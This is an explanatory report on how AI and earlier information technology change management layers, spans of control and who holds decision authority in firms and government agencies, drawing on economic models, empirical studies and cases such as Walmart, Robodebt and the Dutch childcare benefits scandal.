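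### Cookies and supermarkets

Retail chains are the clearest case of headquarters taking decisions from local managers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a system that forecast the number of customers in each store and gave staff instructions on when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra help and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, who described the store manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan".

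Cookie stores suited this treatment because they sold a few similar products, and most of what headquarters needed to know reached it through the tills as numbers. In a 1986 talk, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*, Fields credited the company's success partly to the computer system and a lean management structure. The company then had 350 stores and owned them all. A year later, when it had more than 500, a profile in the Los Angeles Times (1987) described her still reading through a two-inch stack of printed sales updates, with a phone in her other hand.

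By 1993, lenders had taken nearly 80% of Mrs. Fields Cookies in exchange for $46 million in debt relief, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993), and Fields had given up the daily running of the business. The company had started to franchise stores about two years earlier. The newspaper blamed heavy debt and a recession for the company's trouble, so the episode does not show that central control failed. It is much harder to judge whether a company gained from centralizing decisions than to see that it centralized them.

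Walmart moved other decisions from its stores to headquarters and kept them there. In 1987 it connected every store to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through its own satellite network, so headquarters could track sales of each item in real time. By 1991 a system called Retail Link generated each store's orders automatically. Category managers in Bentonville decided which items each store stocked and how many, and negotiated with manufacturers.

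Firms also began to monitor equipment centrally. *How Walmart Leverages IoT to Keep Your Ice Cream Frozen* (Radhakrishnan, 2021) describes sensors in Walmart's American stores that send almost 1.5 billion messages a day about temperature, energy use and the state of machines. Software looks for anything unusual and acts to fix it, so the response to a failing freezer no longer depends on somebody in the store noticing it.

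Walmart has also given its staff tools that let them do more without asking. Walmart's *Retail Rewired* (2025) describes an employee who types in the code for a pair of green shorts and follows directions to the right size, on the shop floor or in the back room. A manager with more than 300 staff uses a translation tool to answer their questions in their own languages. Like the technician's searchable manual, these tools help the person on the spot finish the job, but they don't give the employee a say in how many pairs of shorts the store orders.

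Walmart moved decisions in both directions. Its headquarters in Bentonville took over the choice of stock, which depends on sales figures from thousands of stores and on bargaining power with suppliers. Store staff still decided how to serve the customers in front of them, and the tools helped them do it better. J.C. Penney, by contrast, had given its store managers much of the choice of stock.

### AI lowers both costs at once

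A language model can give the packaging company's technician instructions for repairing a fault he has never seen, which lowers the cost of knowledge. It can also condense his photographs and notes into three lines that a specialist reads in seconds, and then draft the specialist's reply, which lowers the cost of asking. If both costs halve, as in the last row of the table, the technician settles the same breakdowns as before and each specialist supports twice as many technicians. In Garicano's model, AI has a more predictable effect on spans of control than on who decides, because the line between the technician's decisions and the specialist's moves only if one cost falls faster than the other.

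Which cost falls faster depends partly on how the company uses AI. Giving technicians the model as an adviser mainly lowers the cost of knowledge, while giving it to specialists to read everything the technicians write mainly lowers the cost of asking. The New Jersey manufacturers differed in a similar way, depending on whether the computer was in the plant or at head office. It was easy to see where the computer was, and Bloom and colleagues could tell from a company's purchases whether it had bought ERP or an intranet. But one subscription to an AI service can do both jobs, so figures on how many companies have adopted AI will be of little use for telling which way it moves their decisions.

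The earlier technologies are also an uncertain guide to AI because they differ from it. ERP and satellite networks carried figures, and Mrs. Fields could direct its stores from headquarters because baking cookies produces the figures needed to do so. A regional manager's decision to offer a discount depends instead on what the customer told him. Software that reads conversations could extend the Mrs. Fields approach to jobs that earlier systems did not cover.

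Headquarters may also learn more quickly from other companies. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, plant managers keep their say over a new technology while others have little experience with it. An AI model trained on a whole industry's manuals, trade press and complaints could give headquarters much of that experience early and so shorten the period in which new technology favours plant managers, though nobody has yet tested this.

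Garicano's model leaves out companies' aims in using the technology. A company that runs software over its employees' calls usually wants to monitor their behaviour as well as solve their problems. In trucking, drivers lost a right they had held as companies adopted devices to check on them, so the evidence from ERP may make AI look more favourable to local managers than it will prove to be.

Unlike an intranet, AI can also solve problems itself. Economists have started to add AI to Garicano's model of hierarchy, and its effect there depends on whether it takes over the technician's work or the specialist's.

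Finally, earlier computers took time to change how firms were organized. One of the sixteen studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed, which used data on the whole American economy from 1975 to 1985, found delays of up to five years between investment in computers and their full effect. Companies that began using language models widely in 2024 or 2025 may therefore still have much of their reorganization ahead.

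## What has AI done to management layers and authority in firms so far?

Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates employees is already common, though much of it is not AI. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had each type of tool.

| | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
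|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The survey asked about fifteen tools, from software that sets work schedules to software that checks the content or tone of calls and emails. It also counted software that only collects data about workers, such as a program that logs when they start work, so the figures overstate how many firms monitor people with AI. They do indicate how many could easily start, because a firm that already collects the records needs only a model to analyze them. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools. European firms were more likely to track working time or finished tasks than to collect information from calls and emails.

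Workers report less management by software than managers do. In a 2024 survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, more than two-thirds of American workers reported some form of surveillance at work, but about a third said that software managed their tasks or schedules. The gap may exist because a manager may be describing a tool that only one department uses, and workers may not know about every tool their employer uses on them.

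In the OECD survey, 60% of the managers who used these tools said their own decisions had improved, which they attributed to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. Middle managers would probably have reported less autonomy if headquarters had mostly used the tools to take decisions away from them. But the survey did not cover their subordinates, who may have lost the autonomy that the managers gained, or managers whose jobs had already been eliminated. Of the managers who used the tools, 28% worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

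### AI as a junior and AI as an expert

Economists who add AI to Garicano's hierarchy of problem solvers find that its effect depends on how much the AI knows. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe an economy in which each person can solve some share z of all problems. People who know less become workers, who do the routine jobs and pass on the share 1 − z that they cannot solve. People who know more become solvers, who only answer questions. If each question takes a fraction h of the time that a job takes, one solver can support

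n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Workers who know more ask less, so each solver can support more of them. The most knowledgeable solvers end up with the most knowledgeable workers, because that spreads the best advice over the most jobs.

In one theoretical example, people's knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. Without AI, about 76% of people become workers and the rest solvers. The best solver supports about 8.5 workers, each of whom can handle 76% of problems alone.

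Suppose firms can rent AI agents that work on their own and solve 42.5% of problems. Ide and Talamàs call this basic AI, because it can solve as many problems as some human workers. It makes routine work cheap, so firms want more solvers, and the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers. The best solvers switch to supporting AI agents. Those who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before and become less productive. The best solver now supports only about 3.5 agents, because each agent needs help with more than half of its jobs.

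An AI that solves 85% of problems has the opposite effect. It can answer the questions of the least knowledgeable workers, so some human solvers go back to routine jobs. The best solver now supports about 13 agents, which rarely need help.

Solvers handle the hard cases, so basic AI lets more people decide those cases, while advanced AI leaves them to fewer people and to the AI itself. A company or regulator can also restrict AI to giving advice. In the model, this restriction helps the least knowledgeable people most, because the AI assists them without competing for their jobs, but the economy produces less.

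As in Garicano's original model, everyone has the same aims, so nobody needs monitoring. The AI agents also detect when they can't solve a problem, whereas language models often give a wrong answer that looks right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) includes the work of checking the AI's answers. In its model, a firm can use AI to do the workers' jobs, assist the workers, answer workers' questions in place of the experts, or help the experts answer faster. In all four cases, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

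The packaging company's repair business has 100 technicians and four specialists, a span of 25. If AI takes over 40% of the technicians' work, all of it routine, such as diagnosing common faults remotely, the company needs only 60 technicians. There are as many hard breakdowns as before, so it still needs four specialists, and the span falls to 15. The remaining technicians also have to spot the AI's mistakes, so the company hires more knowledgeable ones, who eventually pass fewer problems up to the specialists. If two specialists are then enough, the span rises to 30.

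In the other three cases, the span narrows at first because the company can hire less knowledgeable technicians, who send more problems to the specialists. More repair decisions then move up the hierarchy for a while, even though the company bought the AI to help the people at the bottom. The span widens again once the AI is good enough to take most of this load off the specialists. Xu and colleagues therefore advise companies not to remove senior people early, when they have the most to check.

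Employment figures are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% after 2022, while senior employment held steady or rose. In another, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring fewer people. The model predicts fewer juniors per senior employee in the early stage, if firms mainly use AI to do junior work. But these studies do not show whether decision-making authority changed. How long the early stage lasts depends partly on how quickly AI's mistakes become rarer, and Xu and colleagues do not assume that more capable models make fewer mistakes.

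### What happened when firms bought coordination software

The number of managers can fall for at least two reasons. If a company has 80 engineers who each need two hours of a manager's time a week, and each manager has 40 hours to give, it needs four managers. A tool that lets managers do the same checking in half the time would cut this to two, and so would a tool that lets the engineers settle half of the matters they take to managers among themselves.

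The organization chart is the same with either tool, and each manager has 40 people instead of 20. Managers using the checking tool still make all the decisions they made before, but with the coordination tool, half of the decisions have passed to the engineers.

Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, distinguish tools that raise managers' capacity to supervise from tools that reduce subordinates' need for supervision. Either kind can reduce the number of managers, but only the second kind reliably moves decisions down the hierarchy. To tell which effect had occurred, they looked for a measure of delegation to use alongside the number of managers.

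Gulati and colleagues studied Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen, which give a team a shared plan showing who is doing what. Because such tools can also help a manager check who is late, the researchers surveyed full-time employees, who saw the tools mainly as a way for staff to manage themselves.

Their data covered 3,017 listed American companies from 2010 to 2019. They counted a company as an adopter once one of its job advertisements asked for skill in using the software. By that measure, the number of adopters rose from 106 in 2010 to 1,251 in 2019. They then compared 622 adopters with 941 similar companies in the same industries that never adopted the software, from four years before adoption to four years after. They took the number of managers from online career profiles.

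After adoption, managers' share of employees fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the comparison companies, or about 3% of its average level. Advertisements for non-management jobs used 5% more words associated with making one's own decisions, such as "autonomy", and 7% more words for social skills, such as "teamwork" and "negotiation". The smaller share of managers and greater demand for independent staff suggest that the software moved some decisions down the hierarchy.

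Adopters had about 4% more managers and about 20% more other employees than the comparison suggests they would otherwise have had. So the typical adopter did not shrink its management, but grew and added managers at a lower rate than other employees.

Job advertisements are limited evidence for this finding because they show what a company wants from a recruit, and an employer can ask for independence and then approve every decision. The count of managers is also rough. It relies on seniority in career profiles and classes a quarter of all employees as managers, including some, such as senior scientists, who may supervise nobody. Gulati and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures, including employee reviews and a list of top executives, and found results in the same direction.

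Companies also chose whether to adopt the software, and those that wanted to be less hierarchical may have been more likely to do so. Adopting Tableau, a program for making charts, had no such effect, so the pattern is less likely to come from buying modern software in general. When Gulati and colleagues used adoption by a company's peers to predict its own, they estimated a fall of 6.2 percentage points, more than seven times the main estimate. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and they say they cannot be sure it is causal.

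The study ends three years before ChatGPT. Gulati and colleagues expect AI's effect to depend on how it is used. AI that helps managers supervise could concentrate power in fewer managers without giving workers more autonomy, while AI that helps colleagues work together could have effects like Jira's. They add that AI could increase the number of managers at first by creating new problems for them to handle.

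### What firms stopped asking for after ChatGPT

*Skill Deprioritization*, another study in *Management Science*, examines hiring at 1,820 listed American companies in the twelve months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares companies whose jobs were more exposed to generative AI with those whose jobs were less exposed, and it sorts the skills in their job advertisements by the organizing task they serve.

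The more exposed companies cut their demand for coordination skills by 21% and for skills in dividing work into tasks by 23%. Their demand for skills in monitoring and handling operational problems also fell. These declines grew after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Demand for skills in assigning work to people, designing incentives or resolving conflicts did not clearly change.

The skills that held up, such as assigning work and settling disputes, are close to those managers use to exercise authority, because they involve decisions about other people. The skills that declined mostly involve finding information and passing it on. This suggests that companies expected AI to take over monitoring and relaying information while managers kept making the decisions. Fewer managers could then hold as much total authority as before. The study presents this expectation as an early guess by employers,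 since few firms had reorganized around AI within a year.

GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, gave developers on highly ranked open-source projects free access to its AI coding assistant, Copilot. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compared the activity of 187,000 developers with and without free access, in the year before Copilot's launch and the two years after it. Those with access spent more of their effort on coding and did 24.9% less project management, as MIT Sloan reported. They also worked more on their own and tried more new things. The changes were larger for less able developers.

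Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies, because people who can solve more problems alone need less coordination. In Gulati and colleagues' terms, Copilot acted like a tool for staff, reducing the developers' need for help. The result may not carry over to companies, because open-source developers often choose their own tasks and have no boss who could take decisions back. A company that gives its programmers Copilot also gets a record of everything they ask it, which a manager could read. Hoffmann's team included employees of GitHub and its owner Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

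It also matters what happened to the project management these developers stopped doing. AI may have made some of it unnecessary, or other people may have taken it over. If others took it over, a smaller group ended up sorting the requests and reviewing the changes, and in a software project that group largely decides what goes into the product. The 24.9% drop is consistent with either explanation.

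### Fewer layers and larger teams

Large companies have been removing managers while they adopt AI. Fortune (2025) listed Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among companies that were cutting management layers and using AI agents for routine work. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The megamanager era* that the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, nearly twice as many as in 2013, when Gallup began tracking the number. Meta's new applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager.

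The increase since 2013 cannot all be due to AI, because nearly ten of those years came before ChatGPT. An average can also rise because a few managers have very large teams, while most teams stay the same size. Lichtenberg describes AI as both the cause of the trend and the justification for it, and a company that wants to save on salaries has reason to mention AI whether or not AI made the cuts possible. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities.

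In a 40-hour week, a manager with 12 people could give each of them a little over three hours, and a manager with 50 could give each 48 minutes. Aghion and Tirole's analysis would predict that Meta's engineers decide a great deal for themselves, because their manager has no time to look into most of their decisions. But programmers' work leaves an unusually complete record in code changes, reviews and messages, and software can summarize it. A manager with 48 minutes per engineer and a good summary may interfere more than one with three hours and no summary, so the 50-to-1 ratio does not show who decides at Meta.

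Some large cuts also remove knowledge that nobody had recorded. Lichtenberg reports that one in three human resources leaders said restructuring around AI had caused their organizations to lose critical knowledge that the remaining staff could not replace. If a company cuts its regional managers and loses their knowledge, the executives above them gain formal authority over decisions that they are less able to make well. They may end up approving whatever the salespeople or the software recommend.

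Other evidence suggests that management is not shrinking. The technical publisher O'Reilly argues that managers are helping companies adopt AI, and that an early decline in their jobs would already show up in surveys such as LeadDev's 2026 poll of 600 engineering leaders, which suggests the opposite. More than half of the respondents were engineering managers, so the poll would mostly miss managers who had lost their jobs.

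*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes flatter organization charts alongside steady or rising demand for experienced managers, with no large effect on employment so far. Its authors work at Google DeepMind, and the paper is mainly a theory of optimal firm size. They explain the pattern by distinguishing competence from coordination. Competence raises what a team of any size produces, while coordination determines how large a team can grow before people get in each other's way. In their view, AI has caught up with people on many tasks but still coordinates badly.

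In one model, a team of three coders and three writers produces about 83 units of output, and adding a seventh specialist would lower output per person. A coordinator who is poor at both tasks would produce about 2 units alone, but she adds about 8 to the team's output because she helps the others work together better. In this model, AI that makes coders and writers more productive also raises what a good coordinator adds, so a company can cut layers and still pay more for the managers who remain. This would change if AI agents became better than people at working together. Above a certain level of coordination, a firm run by AI agents would produce more per agent as it grew, and only the size of its market would limit its growth.

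Organization charts also leave out AI agents. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) said the skill that now counts is giving a handful of agents the right work and checking the results. An employee with no human subordinates may choose what ten agents work on and reject what they produce. She has more real authority than before, but it won't show up in figures on direct reports.

### Telling the two apart

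Fewer managers or wider spans of control can mean more authority at the top of a company or more at the bottom. The table shows how other measures should change in each case if everything else at the company stays the same.

| What to measure | AI mainly helps bosses supervise | AI mainly helps staff manage themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of managers | Falls | Falls |
| People per manager | Rises | Rises |
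| What staff may approve alone | Same or less | Same or more |
| Share of decisions that staff refer to a boss | Same or higher | Lower |
| Share of all decisions that a boss changes | Same or higher | Lower |

After the packaging company has removed its regional managers, for example, its order system still shows how many of the salespeople's discounts need approval from the head of sales and how many she changes. If she used to review 300 of 1,000 discounts and change 10, and now reviews 600 and changes 150, she has taken decisions back, regardless of the organization chart.

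A low number of changes is harder to interpret. Salespeople who know that she reads a summary of every call may offer only the discounts she would approve, so she never has to overrule anyone. A company can check for this by looking at the discounts. If salespeople in very different regions start to grant nearly the same discounts, and closer to what she used to prefer, she has gained real authority without changing any orders. If their discounts vary more with the customer's situation than before, the salespeople have gained real authority.

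Surveys also work if their questions are as specific as those Bloom and colleagues asked plant managers. Asking such questions before and after a firm adopts AI would show more than counting its layers, particularly if staff answered them as well as managers. Approval records would be better still, because they show every referral and every change. Companies keep them private, and researchers have so far relied mostly on job advertisements, career profiles and managers' opinions.

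## How do government agencies differ from firms?

The packaging company can change its cap on discounts in an afternoon. A benefits agency can rarely change the limits on its caseworkers' decisions that quickly, because a statute specifies who may grant or refuse a claim and on what grounds. The head of the agency often holds the right to decide claims and delegates it to her staff in writing. She cannot give them more discretion than the statute allows, and she cannot take over appeals that the legislature has assigned to a tribunal. Formal authority in government therefore changes slowly, even though new software can shift real authority as soon as an agency installs it.

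Agencies also lack a measure like the profit on an order, which let the company trust its regional manager with discounts. A caseworker decides well if she follows the law and the claimant gets what he is entitled to, and an agency's accounts don't measure that. The International Growth Centre's *Monitoring public employees* notes that performance pay is often impractical in state organizations, which is one reason governments turn to monitoring instead.

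Cheaper monitoring gives agencies less reason than firms to delegate. In Prendergast's model, a boss delegates more when results become cheap to measure, and less when only effort becomes cheap to measure. Software in an agency can show how long an official spent on a file and whether he completed every step, but seldom whether he reached the right answer. The same tool should therefore push an agency further toward orders from above than a firm. The results that an agency can count, such as cases closed or money recovered, may rise while its decisions get worse.

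### Answering to several principals

A chief executive answers to a board whose members mostly want the same thing. An agency head answers to a minister, a legislature that sets her budget, courts that can strike down her decisions and auditors who read her files. Aghion and Tirole consider how having several principals affects an agent's freedom, treating shared returns separately from shared authority.

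Suppose n partners split the profit from a project equally, and each can investigate. Their effort E and the agent's effort e then satisfy:

(1 − E)<sup>n−1</sup> × (1 − αe)B/n = G′(E)

(1 − E)<sup>n</sup> × b = g′(e)

A partner's search helps only if no other partner has found the answer, and she gets only 1/n of the gain, so she leaves much of the work to the others. In the earlier example with c = 1.2, a single principal and the agent each find the answer half the time. With two partners, each partner finds it 15% of the time, and at least one of them does so 28% of the time. The agent's rate rises to 72%. The partners' combined payoff is 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the single principal, because they interfere less and the agent works harder.

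Cheap monitoring can reverse this. Aghion and Tirole also consider principals who can monitor without effort up to a fixed limit. If each has a 20% chance of finding the answer this way, a lone principal finds it 20% of the time, but at least one of five principals finds it 67% of the time. In the example, the agent's own effort falls from 80% to 33%. A minister, a budget office, an auditor and two legislative committees would come close to this case if each ran software over the same agency's files. Even if none of them watched closely, officials could still expect one of them to overrule their decisions.

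Shared authority matters only when the principals want different things, as ministries and legislative chambers often do. If each principal can veto a project, conflict makes a veto more likely and gives each a reason to study the project herself instead of trusting the others. If they decide more collegially, the agent may be able to exploit their disagreements to get his way. Aghion and Tirole leave the overall effect open because it depends on who agrees with whom and on the voting rule.

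Information also affects the balance among the principals. If a ministry's software reads every case file while the legislature still relies on annual reports and hearings, real authority shifts from the legislature to the minister. A study that measured only how far decisions had moved up or down the agency would miss this shift, because both are at the top.

### From the counter to the system

Low-level officials have long had more real authority than the statutes suggest. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because the shortcuts they take shape how the government treats people. They take shortcuts because they have more cases than time, their instructions are vague or contradictory, and their superiors don't see them dealing with the public. An officer might let polite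 drivers off with a warning, and a welfare worker might spend her afternoon on the claimant who seems most likely to succeed.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers had taken this discretion away from officials in two Dutch agencies, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines. Officials had once judged each student's application from a paper file. Later they typed the details into a program that led them through the decision, which Bovens and Zouridis called a screen-level bureaucracy. By the 1990s computers handled nearly all cases from start to finish. In this system-level bureaucracy, as they called it, the remaining staff built and maintained the system, managed it or answered questions from the public.

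The lawyers and programmers who turned the statute into software now decided what counted as income or as living away from one's parents, and each choice applied to every student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in equal treatment, because two students with the same facts got the same answer. They also saw a constitutional gap, because voters and parliaments monitor ministers and courts review individual decisions, but hardly anyone reviewed the people who wrote the decision rules. They proposed opening those rules to public inspection.

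They did not expect the change to reach work such as teaching, nursing or policing, which depends on judgement and personal contact. Language models make that expectation less certain, because they can read a doctor's letter or a caseworker's notes as well as a date of birth. An agency can also keep the official in place and use the models to show her superiors how she uses her discretion, a kind of monitoring that Lipsky's welfare workers never faced.

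### What happened when governments moved the decision

Governments have run few experiments on who should decide, but economists have worked with them on three.

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, officers in schools, clinics and other public offices buy everyday goods such as paper and cleaning supplies, and an audit office has to approve each purchase before the state pays. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the government to test changes to this system among a random selection of 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Some got more autonomy, with a larger sum to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that auditors could demand. Some got bonuses for good value, some got both, and the rest carried on as before.

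Their results, published in 2021, show that autonomy alone cut prices by 9% with no loss of quality. The gain was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where auditors were prompt. The auditors were agents too, with their own reasons to delay, and a bonus could do little to motivate an officer who could not get a purchase approved.

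In *Autonomy*, a VoxDev article for general readers, Bandiera and her co-authors conclude that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and that officers should have more autonomy, with rigorous audits afterwards. They caution that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job over time. AI could also weaken their argument by removing the delay that prior checks cause. If software approved a sound purchase in seconds, the state could keep its veto and still get most of the savings from autonomy.

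The Indian experiment took discretion away from officials instead. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator that chose which plants to inspect. They doubled the rate of inspection for a random group of plants and required the regulator to spread the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better.

The regulator's own inspections found more extreme polluters than the random ones did. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and simulated both kinds of inspection. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though random visits are an easy standard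 to beat. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew rather little about what each plant emitted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

An agency's central office can use better data to choose which workplaces to inspect, without giving the data to inspectors. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper on the US workplace safety agency, used randomly assigned inspections to estimate which workplaces benefit most from a visit. An inspection cut serious injuries and illnesses by an average of 9% over five years. Sending inspectors where a machine-learning model predicted the largest benefit would have averted 66% more injuries at no extra cost. A central office can analyse records of past injuries, but there was mostly no such record of emissions from Indian plants.

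An experiment in Paraguay compared the two sources of knowledge directly. In 2014 the government began giving farm advisers phones that showed supervisors the advisers' locations. Before assigning phones, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (*Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, 2021) asked the supervisors of 46 larger offices to name the half of their advisers who should get them first. They then used a lottery to assign the phones, which let them measure the effect on both the advisers whom supervisors had named and those they had passed over.

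In offices without phones, 27% of farmers had seen their adviser in the past week. The phones raised this share by about 6 percentage points, even though no bonuses or fines were attached. The share rose by 15.4 points among advisers whom the supervisors had named and fell slightly among the others, though that fall could be due to chance. The supervisors evidently knew which advisers were slacking because they lacked supervision, and most of what they knew was not in the advisers' age, sex, test scores or other details that a ministry could collect.

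Even so, the ministry might have been able to choose who got phones without the supervisors' help. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated the effect of giving phones to three-quarters of advisers. Visits would rise by 4.8 points if the ministry chose the advisers at random and by 7.7 if the supervisors chose them. If the ministry first ran a small trial to learn which kinds of adviser respond, it could raise visits by 9 points with slightly fewer phones. If it knew only how far each adviser had to travel, it would do worse than the supervisors.

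The comparison is biased in the ministry's favor because the main sample had only 94 advisers, and Dal Bó and colleagues built and tested the prediction on the same people. But it shows that a central office has to measure the result, here by phoning thousands of farmers, and then experiment before it can replace local judgement. Dal Bó and colleagues expect the benefits of decentralization to shrink as information technology improves.

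The supervisors may also have been biased in their choices. All but one belonged to the governing party, and they were less likely to name fellow party members for tracking. Either those advisers needed tracking less or their supervisors were protecting them.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency removed its officials' judgement on a much larger scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019, Mortgage Business reported in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

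The agency had long compared the income that people on benefits declared with what their employers told the tax office. When the two did not match, a compliance officer used to investigate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), a human took part in every investigation. Officers checked about 20,000 files a year, the ones most likely to involve an overpayment. They phoned the person concerned and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay dates.

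Under Robodebt, software sent the person a letter asking her to explain the mismatch online. If she did not, the software divided her annual income from tax office records evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the agency was sending 20,000 notices a week.

Suppose that a student earned $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then earned nothing and claimed benefits from January to June, and that the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $300 a fortnight. She declared everything correctly and owed nothing. The software averages her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, or $500 each, and calculates that the agency overpaid her by $100 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The agency bills her for $1,300 and could add a 10% penalty. The law went by her earnings in each fortnight, which the annual total left out. Hayek's complaint that statistics leave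 out the particular circumstances of time and place applies closely here.

Officers lost the discretion to ask questions before the agency claimed a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced this to the planned savings, which depended on keeping staff out of the process. The agency therefore left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to send callers back to the website. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By January 2017, income averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

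Many people could see the mistake, but none of them had the right to stop the scheme. Debtors could see it if they still had payslips from up to five years before. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the law. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as "extremely rigid", since it would keep applying its rules until somebody rewrote them.

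The people who could have rewritten the rules had been given a false account. The commission found that the proposal that went to cabinet left out averaging and stated falsely that the method of assessing income would not change. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the department first supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and held back the 2014 warning until he pressed for earlier advice. In 2022 a Senate committee complained that the government had repeatedly failed to hand over key information. The department, as agent, was playing its principals against each other, while one of those principals, the government, was itself withholding information from the Senate.

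Ministers judged success by the savings, which grew whenever somebody paid a false debt. The whole package of measures was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Even if ministers had monitored the agency better, it would have helped little if they had kept judging success by the savings.

In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and apologized (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including properly consulting frontline staff when designing programmes, having senior executives spend time on the front line, publishing the rules inside automated systems, and giving a body the power to audit them. The commission also referred six people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported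 on them in March 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and corrects the amount later. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back whole years of benefit. The government estimated at the time that about 26,000 parents were affected.

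Software caused less of the harm here than in Australia. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so if a family received €12,000 and failed to pay the last €300 of its own share of the nursery's bill, the official had to reclaim the full €12,000. An official with discretion might have reclaimed a few hundred euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's reading until October 2019. If the authority also attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, the family could not get an ordinary payment plan.

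From 2013 the tax authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to examine, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who checked the flagged files got no explanation of why the model had picked them. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

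As in Australia, the warnings came from subordinates and from outside the agency. In 2017 one of the tax authority's own legal advisers wrote a memo arguing that a group of parents had been wronged and should get compensation. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of it only in 2020. The national ombudsman also criticized the authority's treatment of these parents in 2017.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament for passing a law that made no allowance for hardship, the courts for enforcing it, and the ministries for misinforming parliament. Each of these principals had relied on the others to soften the rule. The government resigned in January 2021.

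### What agencies do now

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how US civilian agencies use AI. It concentrates on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as someone's rights, safety, job or access to public services. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The rules do not cover national security systems.

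The definition fits a program like Robodebt well, but the monitoring of officials less well. It clearly covers software that recommends whom to dismiss, but a digest of an official's emails may not count as a principal basis for any decision, even if his supervisor makes up her mind while reading it.

That gap matters because top officials have shown interest in such digests. In February 2025 federal employees received an email asking them to list five things they had done in the past week. NBC News reported, citing unnamed sources, that a language model would read the answers to help decide whose work was essential. Elon Musk, who led the DOGE cost-cutting effort, replied that no model was needed and that the email only tested whether employees could answer. In April 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE staff had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that AI was monitoring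 employees' messages for hostility to President Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but did not directly address the surveillance claim.

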